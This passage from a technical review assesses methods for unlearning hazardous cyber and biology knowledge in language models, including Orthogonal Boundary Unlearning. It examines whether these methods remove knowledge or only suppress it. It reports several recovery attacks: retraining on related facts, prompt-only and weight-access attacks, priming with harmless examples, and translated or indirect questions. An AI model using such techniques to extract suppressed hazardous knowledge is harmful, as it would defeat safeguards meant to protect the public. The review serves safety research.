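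These results are encouraging for rare facts, which a developer can list, but a general skill can't be written out as a list of 25 items. Someone would also have to write the nearest tier for virology, which requires knowing exactly which harmless facts are closest to the hazardous ones.

### Same vocabulary, different purpose

Even with good data, a method may respond to particular words instead of their meanings. When Peleg and colleagues used the simpler training set, RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", whatever the subject, but not to lowercase "challenger".

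Hu and colleagues found a similar weakness using BLUR. They replaced wrong options in MMLU questions with terms common in WMDP's forget set, a change that shouldn't affect anyone who knows the answer. This lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 49.7% for the model treated with RMU. Accuracy changed by less than two points for models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, which trains the model to depart from its original answers only on the forget set.

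BLUR's main test combines two questions in one prompt, one that the unlearned model should fail and one that it should answer. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues turned biology and chemistry items into open questions and paired them with questions on seven college subjects, such as astronomy and sociology. They measured how much of the original model's answer to the college question reappeared, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. Across five unlearning methods, this share was 0.19 to 0.33 when they asked the college question alone and 0.03 to 0.10 when they added a WMDP question, a three- to sixfold drop.

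Some of that drop may not come from unlearning. The original model also words its answers differently when given two questions at once, and Hu and colleagues don't report its score on the joined prompts. The pairs are also artificial. Pairing a question about Euler's theorem with one about norovirus can test whether a hazardous topic disrupts the rest of a prompt, but the pair isn't dual-use in the way the Botox question is.

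*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) comes closer to that case by pairing harmful and harmless uses of the same concept. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, and cybersecurity is the most common, with 302 pairs. One pair contrasts a request for a script to steal user data with a question about how to protect it. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers, which come from an existing dataset, and GPT-5 wrote the harmless counterparts.

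Kale and Harris first fine-tuned each model on both halves, then made it unlearn the harmful half. A judge model scored answers to harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to harmless questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Contextual separation is helpfulness minus harmfulness. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
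| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half and on refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent suppressed both uses together. RMU separated them best of the unlearning methods, but achieved half the separation of a model that never trained on the harmful answers. RMU's separation grew with model size, from 0.26 on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 to 0.53 on the 32-billion-parameter version. No concept was reliably easy to separate. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

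The refusal-trained model also beat every unlearning method, although it had not undergone unlearning. The separation score therefore measures how a model behaves and is weak evidence of what it still knows. Differences in writing style between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 may also have helped models tell the two halves apart. Kale and Harris excluded inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so their pairs test moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation and leave out the biological weapons knowledge that WMDP was meant to represent.

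## A test on paired benign and hazardous questions

Ronchetti used the ConceptGuard pairs to test projection where harmless and harmful uses of a concept lie close together. His method, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU), protects the directions a model uses for the harmless questions and tries to remove hazardous cyber knowledge through the remaining directions. The "boundary" in the name refers to the wording of the pairs, and Ronchetti says he did not measure how close the two questions in a pair are inside the model.

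### Protecting the harmless half

Ronchetti split the pairs at random into 2,076 for training and 519 for testing. He ran the harmless training questions through the model and recorded the input $h_t$ that each edited layer received at every word. The method then averages their outer products:

$$K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t h_t^\top,$$

where $N$ is the total number of words. As in GPM, the leading eigenvectors of $K$ form the protected subspace, and an energy threshold fixes how many. At a threshold of 95%, at most 5% of the harmless inputs' squared length lies outside the protected subspace on average.

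OBU records a vector for every word, whereas NSRU, a similar method from Ju and colleagues, records only one per text. The extra vectors let OBU estimate a much larger subspace, which also includes the directions of common words. Ronchetti expects including these directions to protect general fluency.

The hazardous training data, which determine what OBU removes, are 800 passages from WMDP's cyber forget set. Ronchetti used the pairs only to determine what OBU protects and to test it.

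### A projected adapter and a one-step edit

Both versions of OBU change the attention output weights in the last quarter of the layers. These weights convert the information attention gathers from earlier words into an update to the model's running activations.

The first version trains a rank-8 LoRA adapter that receives only the unprotected part of each input, as in NSRU. It uses gradient ascent on the hazardous passages, with no retain term and no examples of refusals. To stop the loss from growing without limit, it minimises

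$$-c\tanh(L/c),$$

where $L$ is the loss on a passage and $c$ is 5. This objective can't fall below −5. Its gradient is the one from ordinary gradient ascent multiplied by $1-\tanh^2(L/c)$, which is 0.86 at a loss of 2 and 0.07 at a loss of 10, so the steps shrink as the model forgets.

The second version edits the weights in one step, without training. It finds the main directions of the hazardous passages and builds a projector $P_f$ that keeps only the part of a vector along them. With $P$ as the projector that removes the protected part, the new weights are

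$$W' = W - WP_fP.$$

The edit cancels the layer's response to whatever remains of an input after $P$ and then $P_f$ have acted on it.

The layer in the earlier example has weights $(2,1)$ and protected direction $(1,0)$. If the hazardous direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, the edit changes the weights to $(2,-0.6)$. The output for the hazardous input falls from 2 to 0.72, and the output for $(1,0)$ stays at 2. Without $P$, the hazardous output would fall to zero, but the output for $(1,0)$ would fall to 0.8.

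With a single hazardous direction, the edit removes a fraction of the response equal to the fraction of that direction's squared length that lies outside the protected subspace. Here that fraction is 64%. If it were 1%, the edit would remove only 1% of the response. Unlike the one-step edit, the adapter could partly compensate by growing larger.

### Free dimensions and hazardous content

Protecting benign questions so similar to the hazardous ones might leave no room for an edit. Ronchetti checked this by measuring the protected subspace in four small open models: Google's Gemma-3-4B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B and IBM's Granite-4.2-3B. He took activations at three depths in each model, between halfway and three-quarters of the way through.

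With 500 harmless questions, thresholds of 90%, 95% and 99% left on average 85.8%, 73.4% and 41.0% of the dimensions free. At the 99% threshold, the free share ranged from 27% in one SmolLM3 layer to 73% in one Gemma layer.

The protected subspace grows with the number of questions. At the 95% threshold, it took up 4.0% of the dimensions with 10 questions, 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500. Ronchetti points out that it grew much more slowly than the number of questions. But the share can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow eventually, and it hadn't stopped growing at 500 questions. At the 99% threshold, the subspace took up 980 of the 2,560 dimensions in one Granite layer with 100 questions and 1,728 with 500.

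These figures describe the activations passed between layers, but OBU's edits act on the inputs to the attention output weights. Those inputs are more compact. With 100 questions and a 95% threshold, the protected share averaged only 8.0% in the last quarter of the layers, which is where Ronchetti gets his headline figure of 92% free. The edits used 2,076 questions, and he doesn't give the protected share for that many.

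The number of free dimensions doesn't show whether the hazardous knowledge lies in them, so it isn't enough to support Ronchetti's conclusion that the models have enough room for unlearning. If an input pointed in a random direction, about 92% of its squared length would fall in the free 92% of dimensions. But the hazardous questions aren't random, and their wording closely matches that of the protected harmless questions. If they used each direction to the same extent as those questions, at most 5% of their squared length would lie outside the protected subspace at the 95% threshold, and at most 1% at the 99% threshold, however many dimensions were free.

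A more relevant quantity is the squared length of the part of an input that lies in the free directions, $\|Ph\|^2$, which Ju and colleagues call null-space energy. Dividing it by $\|h\|^2$ gives the share of the input that an edit can act on. Ronchetti does not report this share for the WMDP passages or the hazardous questions, although his one-step edit already requires the passages' activations.

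A variance threshold can also be misleading when a few directions account for most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in layers 3 to 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, a single principal component accounts for 87% to 93% of the variance, compared with about 4% to 5% in untrained copies of the model. If one direction accounts for 92.7%, a 95% threshold requires covering only 2.3 of the remaining 7.3 percentage points, or less than a third.

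Gemma seems to have a similar pattern. With 500 questions, five directions were enough to reach the 90% threshold at layer 17, but the 99% threshold needed 688. The lower threshold leaves almost all of the space free, but that free space may contain much of what the model uses to tell harmless questions apart.

*Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) found that low-variance components in the middle layers of an image classifier held information that helped a second classifier sort the images. Hazardous knowledge might also occupy such components, so removing even a small share of squared length could be enough for unlearning, but the only way to find out is to try removing the knowledge.

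### Results on four models

The table gives Ronchetti's results at the 95% threshold as percentages. The first column of figures, calculated from his separation scores, is the share of the 519 hazardous test questions that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Model and version | Hazardous questions answered | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 22.5 | 49.3 | 73.9 |
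| Projected adapter | 3.9 | 48.0 | 72.9 |
| One-step edit | 22.2 | 48.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 30.6 | 41.1 | 57.1 |
| Projected adapter | 23.3 | 40.6 | 56.3 |
| One-step edit | 40.9 | 39.1 | 54.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B, original | 98.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 |
| Projected adapter | 99.6 | 42.1 | 58.2 |
| One-step edit | 99.6 | 41.6 | 57.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, original | 78.0 | 38.4 | 52.4 |
| Projected adapter | 66.9 | 28.1 | 32.3 |
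| One-step edit | 73.2 | 31.5 | 41.1 |

The projected adapter made Qwen refuse most of the hazardous questions it had previously answered, but WMDP accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. On Gemma, the adapter had a smaller effect on refusals and almost none on WMDP. The one-step edit made Gemma answer more hazardous questions than before. At the 99% threshold, it also raised the share that Qwen answered from 22.5% to 38.3%.

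Granite is the only model whose WMDP accuracy came close to chance, and its general knowledge collapsed at the same time. The adapter was barely selective on Granite, removing 77% of its WMDP accuracy and 73% of its MMLU accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Across both versions and all three thresholds, Granite's MMLU score fell by 1.6 to 2 times as many points as its WMDP score. A stricter threshold reduced both losses. With the adapter at the 99% threshold, MMLU accuracy recovered to 43.3%, but WMDP accuracy also rose, to 33.3%.

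Ronchetti notes this pattern. His protected subspace contains only what the ConceptGuard questions use, and nothing in the training protects the rest of MMLU's 57 subjects. He had criticised earlier methods for protecting general text but neglecting topics close to the hazard. The Granite result suggests that protecting only those topics leaves general knowledge unprotected. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* recommends retained data that covers both, though a broader mixture would usually take up more dimensions.

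### Refusal without forgetting

Ronchetti concludes that the adapter mainly steers models towards refusing and doesn't erase the underlying facts. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen at the 99% threshold. The share of hazardous questions it answered fell from 22.5% to 3.5%, while its WMDP accuracy fell from 49.32% to 49.27%, a difference of one question in 1,987.

The adapter's training contained no refusals, so Ronchetti suggests that it works by making technical answers less likely, which leaves refusals as the most likely alternative in models that already tend to refuse. If a model starts an answer with a refusal 30% of the time and with technical content 70% of the time, making the technical content ten times less likely relative to the refusal raises the refusal rate to about 81%. If refusals start at 1%, the same change raises them only to about 9%. SmolLM3 fits this account, since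 it refused almost nothing before training and even less afterwards.

The subjects of the questions also suggest that the shift in behaviour is general. Training used only cyber passages, but cybersecurity accounts for about 12% of the ConceptGuard pairs, or roughly 60 of the 519 test questions. Qwen answered about 97 fewer hazardous questions after training. More than 30 of the new refusals must therefore have come from other categories, although some of those categories, such as social engineering, are related to security.

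Ronchetti's choice of layers may have contributed to the weak forgetting. He chose the last quarter partly because it has the most room for an edit. The protected subspace takes up 8.0% of the dimensions there, compared with 11.7% in the first quarter. He also argues that later layers distinguish harmless from hazardous intent more clearly. That may make them a good place to trigger refusals, but the knowledge isn't necessarily stored there.

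*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared edits to the early, middle and late layers of Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model, using TOFU's invented authors. Late-layer edits largely preserved useful skills but produced much weaker forgetting than middle-layer edits. Early-layer edits did badly on both measures.

Ronchetti lists the knowledge that the model still shows on multiple-choice questions as a limitation. He warns that someone who has already narrowed a problem to a few options could still use the model to pick the right one.

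### Answered is not the same as correct

OBU's main evidence that harmless skills survive is "boundary accuracy", which stayed above 99% in every configuration. This is the share of harmless test questions that the model doesn't refuse, so a fluent but wrong answer counts as a success. The measure can therefore detect new refusals but not a loss of knowledge. The original models already scored between 99.6% and 100%. On Granite with the projected adapter, boundary accuracy was 99.8% even though MMLU had fallen by 20 points.

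Ronchetti takes the term "contextual separation" from Kale and Harris but calculates the score from refusals alone, without measuring how helpful the answers are. Qwen's score of 0.96 therefore isn't comparable with the 0.31 that RMU achieved in Kale and Harris's tests. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.77 before Ronchetti modified it.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 100 safe, expert-level questions close to WMDP's biology questions and 100 close to its cyber questions. The original models answered at least 96% of them correctly. After RMU removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU score fell by about one point, but its accuracy on the neighbouring biology questions fell from 98% to 47%.

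They also tested OrthoGrad, which projects the unlearning gradient away from retained gradients. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning.

| Model and subject | WMDP | MMLU | Safe neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 69.1 → 27.4 | 60.1 → 53.8 | 100 → 38 |
| Llama-3-8B, cyber | 44.4 → 27.6 | 60.1 → 41.1 | 97 → 57 |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 65.9 → 30.7 | 58.7 → 52.7 | 98 → 36 |
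| Zephyr-7B, cyber | 41.8 → 25.0 | 58.7 → 44.1 | 96 → 30 |

A human expert checked the cyber questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The losses of 40 to 66 points are still far too large for a small sample to explain. OBU might do better on such questions because it protects matched activations, whereas OrthoGrad protects gradients, but counting refusals can't show whether it does.

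### Priming and relearning

Ronchetti ran two more tests on Qwen, both at the 95% threshold, and included an adapter trained without projection as a control. In the priming test, he placed harmless questions and their answers before each hazardous question. The table shows the percentage of hazardous questions that each version answered.

| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | No examples | One | Two | Four |
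|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.9 | 37.4 | 19.3 | 16.0 |
| Projected adapter | 1.5 | 15.8 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| One-step edit | 18.7 | 30.1 | 15.8 | 12.1 |
| Adapter without projection | 4.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The figures without examples are a few points lower than in the main results, even though both used the same models and questions. With the projected adapter, a single harmless example raised the share of questions answered about tenfold, though it stayed well below the original model's share. This again suggests that the refusals depend heavily on context.

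The adapter without projection resisted priming much better. Ronchetti suggests that it had damaged the model's ability to process the harmless examples, which projection preserved. That is plausible, but he measured no loss on harmless questions with this adapter either, so the test doesn't show that projection protected anything. He also doesn't report this adapter's MMLU score, which might reveal the damage.

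Projection did weaken forgetting. WMDP accuracy started at 49.4% in this test and fell to 47.3% without projection, compared with 48.2% with it.

For the relearning test, Ronchetti trained the altered models for 100 steps on 200 held-out cyber passages and counted the steps they took to regain half of their lost WMDP accuracy. The adapter without projection passed that point within 30 steps and ended at 49.8%, slightly above the original model. Neither version of OBU regained any of its lost accuracy.

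This could mean that projection makes relearning harder, but it is weak evidence of durable removal because the model had lost little knowledge to begin with. The projected adapter had lowered accuracy by 1.2 points (about 24 of 1,987 questions) and the one-step edit by 1.0 point (about 20), so recovering half the loss means answering 10 to 12 more questions correctly. Ronchetti acknowledges that the margin is narrow and calls for longer training that can change all the weights.

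### Missing comparisons

Ronchetti also acknowledges that he didn't compare OBU with RMU or NPO, and that all four models have only three to four billion weights. Kale and Harris found that RMU separated harmful from harmless uses better in larger Qwen models, so Ronchetti's results may not hold for larger models. The experiments also provide little evidence about biology. Ronchetti cites pathogen enhancement as a reason for the work, but he used only cyber passages for unlearning and only WMDP's cyber questions for testing.

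Comparing projection with other methods could have shown whether projection or the subject caused the weak forgetting. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, projection lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber accuracy from 44.5% to 33.8%. RMU lowered it further, to 30.4%, but left MMLU accuracy at 42.4%, compared with 48.7% for projection. NPO did worse than projection on both measures, with 34.1% on cyber and 44.0% on MMLU.

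NSRU also edits only attention weights, yet it brought Zephyr-7B's cyber accuracy close to chance, so that restriction doesn't fully explain OBU's small effect on WMDP. With NSRU, Ju and colleagues edited more of the attention weights than OBU does, protected fewer dimensions, trained on about 12 times as many examples and taught the model replacement answers. Any of these differences could account for the larger fall in accuracy.

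## How removal is told apart from suppression

Ronchetti's modified Qwen model refused most hazardous questions but still did about as well on WMDP as before, so it had clearly kept the knowledge. When a WMDP score falls, the cause is harder to identify. The knowledge may have been removed, so that the weights no longer hold it, or only suppressed, so that it stops showing in the model's answers but someone could still recover it from the weights.

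Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Had it dated from 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning removes the date, nothing in the resulting weights should reveal which year was correct. In symbols,

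$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights, $U$ the unlearning procedure, and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

A benchmark score measures how a model responds to one form of question. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cyber material and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the two researchers scored the same questions in two ways. Some models were close to chance under the usual scoring by answer letter. The second method compared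 the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. By that measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

According to the same account, models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO appeared to form the correct answer partway through their layers, then suppress it by lowering its probability in the last layers.

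Indirect questions can also get around unlearning. A multi-step question might ask for the capital of the country where an author was born, without asking for the country itself. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, 2026) finds that such questions tend to use other pathways through the model, which unlearning often leaves intact.

### Recovering facts that the retraining data leave out

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test to distinguish removal from suppression. It needs a set of independent facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The tester splits the facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$, and makes the model unlearn both. The tester then retrains the model on $T$ alone and asks it about $V$.

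If the model answers the questions about $V$ after retraining on $T$, it can't have learned the answers from $T$, so they must still have been in the weights. Retraining on $T$ brings them out because unlearning treated both parts alike. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency not to state such facts, retraining it to state those in $T$ weakens that tendency for $V$ as well.

Recovering the facts in this test is stronger evidence than failing to recover them. Suppose each question has two equally likely answers, and a tester can use the weights to pick the right one 90% of the time. The weights must then hold at least 0.53 of the one bit of information in each answer. If the tester does no better than chance, the weights may not contain the facts, or the tester may have used the wrong method.

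Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts that models learn in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions from subjects with little in common, and WMDP questions. They filtered the WMDP questions to drop those that tested skills or relied on the same facts as others. They measured the recovery rate,

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

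In these 2024 experiments, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on random incorrect answers. These results are for settings that lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5%. None of the methods used projection. Xiao and colleagues later ran the same kind of test on cyber questions. After unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 54.6% in the test, compared with 57.6% before unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that avoid widely shared directions recovered less accuracy.

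The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 42% by guessing. A rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from chance to the original score. Most of the knowledge would have returned, but somewhat less than 88% of it.

Deeb and Roger tested whether these methods failed to remove the facts because they also had to protect other skills. They applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%. Retraining still restored most of the dates, and often did so even after unlearning with no retain term. This is discouraging for projection, which mainly changes how a method protects retained skills. If the facts stay in the weights even when the unlearning update is unrestricted, adding a restriction won't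 by itself remove them.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the first half still held the birthdays. Accuracy on the birthdays in the forget set fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented birthdays remained at 82%. Retraining brought accuracy on the forget set back up to 83%.

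The test could still miss hidden knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place in the model, because training on one fact would then do little to recover the others. It also can't measure the loss of a skill such as coding, because coding exercises can't be split into independent halves. Training on one half improves performance on the other. The same problem affects the dual-use skills that matter most in cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in software.

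### Recovering knowledge and learning it afresh

Earlier relearning tests often counted how many training steps a model needed to regain its lost accuracy. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows what number to expect. A model that recovers quickly may have kept the knowledge, or it may just learn quickly. Slow recovery is ambiguous too, because some methods slow later training without removing any knowledge. Ronchetti's relearning test on Qwen also counted steps.

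An unlearned model should be compared with one that never had the knowledge and receives the same retraining. If the unlearned model rises to 60% accuracy and the comparison model to 55%, most of the improvement came from the retraining data, and only the remaining five points suggest that unlearning left some of the knowledge behind.

It is easy to compare an unlearned model with one that never learned the facts when the facts are invented. Deeb and Roger trained a model on some of a set of invented birthdays it had never seen, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest. For knowledge from pretraining, the same comparison would require training a second model from scratch on data without the hazardous material. Testing with independent facts can substitute for that second model, because a model that never knew the held-out facts $V$ should stay near chance on them after training on the other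 facts $T$.

Testing on invented facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is. For invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent with a retain term and after training on incorrect answers, but it remained high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse.

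### What remains inside the model

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used TOFU to compare unlearned models with one that had learned only the retained authors. The researchers first looked for traces of the forgotten authors inside each model, using questions that each point to a forgotten author without giving the name. They translated activations from the middle and later layers into words and checked whether any part of the name was among the ten highest-ranked. They counted only questions where the model's answer didn't reveal the name.

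Let $A$ be the share of these questions for which the name appears internally. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}.$$

If the name appears for 80% of questions in the original model, 20% in the never-trained model and 62% in the unlearned model, the score is 0.7. A score of 0 would mean the unlearned model had no more internal access to the names than a model that never learned them.

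Song and colleagues audited 398 public models from eight unlearning methods, none of them based on projection. The names were more accessible than in the never-trained model in 85% of cases, and the median score was 0.69. NPO was an exception, with a median of 0. Two methods that train a model to say it doesn't know the answer had medians of 0.59 and 1. The collection covers many settings of each method, including some that fail ordinary forgetting tests, so the 85% figure doesn't describe well-tuned unlearning.

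They then retrained a sample of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the never-trained model the same retraining and subtracted its gains. Models with higher audit scores recovered more (rank correlation 0.35) and needed fewer steps to do so (correlation −0.70). Among models that had passed a basic forgetting test, the correlation between audit score and recovery was only 0.18. The audit also couldn't predict which facts would return. A fact that returned had a higher score than one that didn't in 50.4% of comparisons, about what chance would give.

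Using the audit as a training target made the unlearning easier to reverse. When Song and colleagues penalised internal access during unlearning, the average audit score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of lost facts that came back after retraining rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. The model had learned to keep the names out of the places the audit measured.

Some of the public models did resist retraining. Song and colleagues picked out versions with deep or shallow forgetting, using a separate measure based on transplanting activations between models. With gradient ascent and a retain term, 2.5% of lost facts returned in the deep versions and 80% in the shallow ones. The settings matter a great deal, although these were again facts the models had learned in fine-tuning.

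### Attacks that leave the weights unchanged

People who use a model through an online service can change only what they type. Diamant and colleagues tested five unlearning methods against attacks that change only the prompt. One attack needs access to the weights to work out what text to add, while two others need only the model's replies. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions under the more successful of those two. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% and Zephyr-7B 65.9%. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains a model to avoid words that would show expertise in the subject.

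| Method | Llama: no attack | Llama: text only | Llama: with weights | Zephyr: no attack | Zephyr: text only | Zephyr: with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.0 | 25.7 | 28.1 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 36.4 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 25.9 | 49.1 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 49.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 25.3 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 24.7 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 30.7 | 29.6 | 47.4 |

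OrthoGrad, the only projection method in the table, looked almost as successful as RMU on Llama until the attacker had the weights. Accuracy then recovered more than with any other method. Since nobody had retrained the model, it can't have learned the biology from new documents during the attack. On cyber questions, the same attack raised OrthoGrad's accuracy on Llama from 27.6% to 40.0%, compared with 44.4% before unlearning.

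The Zephyr result is less clear. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so an attack could reach Zephyr's 47.4% by pushing the model towards long answers. Llama's 62.5% is too high to explain this way. Diamant and colleagues didn't test how much an attack can gain from guessing, which they could have done by attacking a model that had never learned the material.

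RMU withstood these attacks best, but on Llama it had also lowered MMLU from 60.1% to 40.2%, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model. On Zephyr, where MMLU barely fell, RMU still resisted the attacks better than the other methods.

Unlearning can also suppress harmless knowledge. After unlearning with ELM, Zephyr answered only 28% of the safe questions close to WMDP's biology material, but it answered 93% when the prompt began with other safe biology questions and their answers. Much of the apparent damage to its knowledge of safe biology was therefore suppression.

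Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, relied entirely on text to tell removal from suppression. Microsoft Research described the study in a November 2026 post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026). The team fine-tuned a three-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU's invented authors, compared six unlearning methods, and attacked the four that change the weights: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. None of the six uses projection. The attacks used eight styles of prompt to ask 40 questions about two of the authors the model was meant to forget.

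A judge model scored each answer by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. Across the four unlearning methods, between 72.8% and 84.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 87.5% on the model before unlearning. Yet three of the methods had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on TOFU's standard measure of forgetting.

These leak rates are probably too high. A person who checked ten of the judge's decisions agreed with seven. In one of the other three, the model had invented occupations for an author's parents, and the judge gave the answer a score of 0.74. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In one of the paper's main examples, the model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti. Other leaks, such as the name of a literary prize, are more convincing. Gupta and colleagues used a model that had never learned these authors to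 measure forgetting, but they report no attacks on that model, so we can't tell from their results which answers were recovered facts and which were good guesses.

Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of cases. But Gupta and colleagues detected these leaks by counting words shared with the reference answer, using a threshold they hadn't checked against human judgement, so the figure is hard to compare with the English results.

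### Why the results are hard to compare

All four studies tested RMU, and their results range from almost no recovery to almost complete recovery.

| Study | What the tester could do | Source of the knowledge | Never-trained model given the same test | Result for RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Retrain on other facts | Pretraining | No, except for invented birthdays | At least 88% of original accuracy |
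| Song and colleagues | Retrain on other authors | Fine-tuning | Yes | 0% of lost facts revived in deep versions, 69.5% in shallow ones |
| Diamant and colleagues | Change the prompt, with or without the weights | Pretraining | No | Biology accuracy of at most 28.1% on Llama and 36.4% on Zephyr |
| Gupta and colleagues | Change the prompt, without the weights | Fine-tuning | No | 84.3% of attacks succeeded |

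Access to the model's weights explains part of the difference. RMU disturbs activations on hazardous text, and changing the prompt may not undo this, whereas retraining can change the weights that cause the disturbance. But access can't explain why RMU did well against the prompts of Diamant and colleagues and badly against those of Gupta and colleagues. The two studies also used different models, kinds of knowledge and scoring rules.

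Longer retraining gives hidden knowledge more chance to return, but if the data are related to the test questions, it also teaches the model more of the answers. Retraining on the removed texts will raise accuracy even if unlearning worked perfectly. Deeb and Roger retrained on facts independent of the test questions, so they could retrain for longer without teaching the model the answers.

"Recovery" can be measured in several ways. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on four-option questions from 60% to 30%, and retraining raises it to 45%. A paper could report recovery as 75% of the original accuracy, 57% of the original margin over the 25% expected from guessing, or 50% of the accuracy lost.

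## Methods that leave shared directions untouched

Relearning tests often restore most of the knowledge a model seemed to have lost. Three recent methods are based on the idea that this happens because ordinary unlearning mainly changes high-variance directions, which many kinds of text share. On this account, those changes harm other skills, and further training on related text easily reverses them. Unlearning should therefore leave the shared directions alone and change the ones that carry details specific to the forget set.

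Sondej and Yang proposed Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) in 2025. Sondej and colleagues developed its successor, RepSelect, and Xiao and colleagues developed Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). GPM and NSRU use retained data to find the directions to protect, but these three methods usually find the directions to avoid in the forget set itself. Their designers assume that the features hazardous texts share most, such as ordinary English and basic biology, don't make them hazardous.

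### Why relearning repairs shared directions

Suppose a model is trained to forget that Paris is the capital of France. The training can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing that fact, but also by damaging the model's knowledge of the word "capital" or its tendency to predict an answer after "is".

Sondej and Yang tested how specific such an update is by computing it for Llama-3.2-1B and comparing it with the updates for other sentences. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.84 for the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but only about 0.1 for other kinds of facts, such as the fact that salt contains sodium. When the original fact about Paris was stated in German, the similarity was 0.54, and in Portuguese it was 0.04. The update depended at least as much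 on the wording of the sentence as on the fact it stated.

If someone then retrains the model on the capitals of other countries, training repairs its handling of "capital" and "is", because the new sentences contain both words. This can also restore the fact about Paris, even though no training sentence included it.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports an extreme case of such a repair. Gradient ascent had reduced Zephyr-7B to 26.3% on general questions, close to guessing. Relearning raised that score to 54.5% and raised accuracy on the forgotten material by 16.5 percentage points. The paper concludes that relearning had partly repaired a collapsed model rather than restored the targeted knowledge. RMU hadn't caused such a collapse on the same model, but relearning after RMU raised accuracy on the forgotten material even more, by 27.8 points from near chance.

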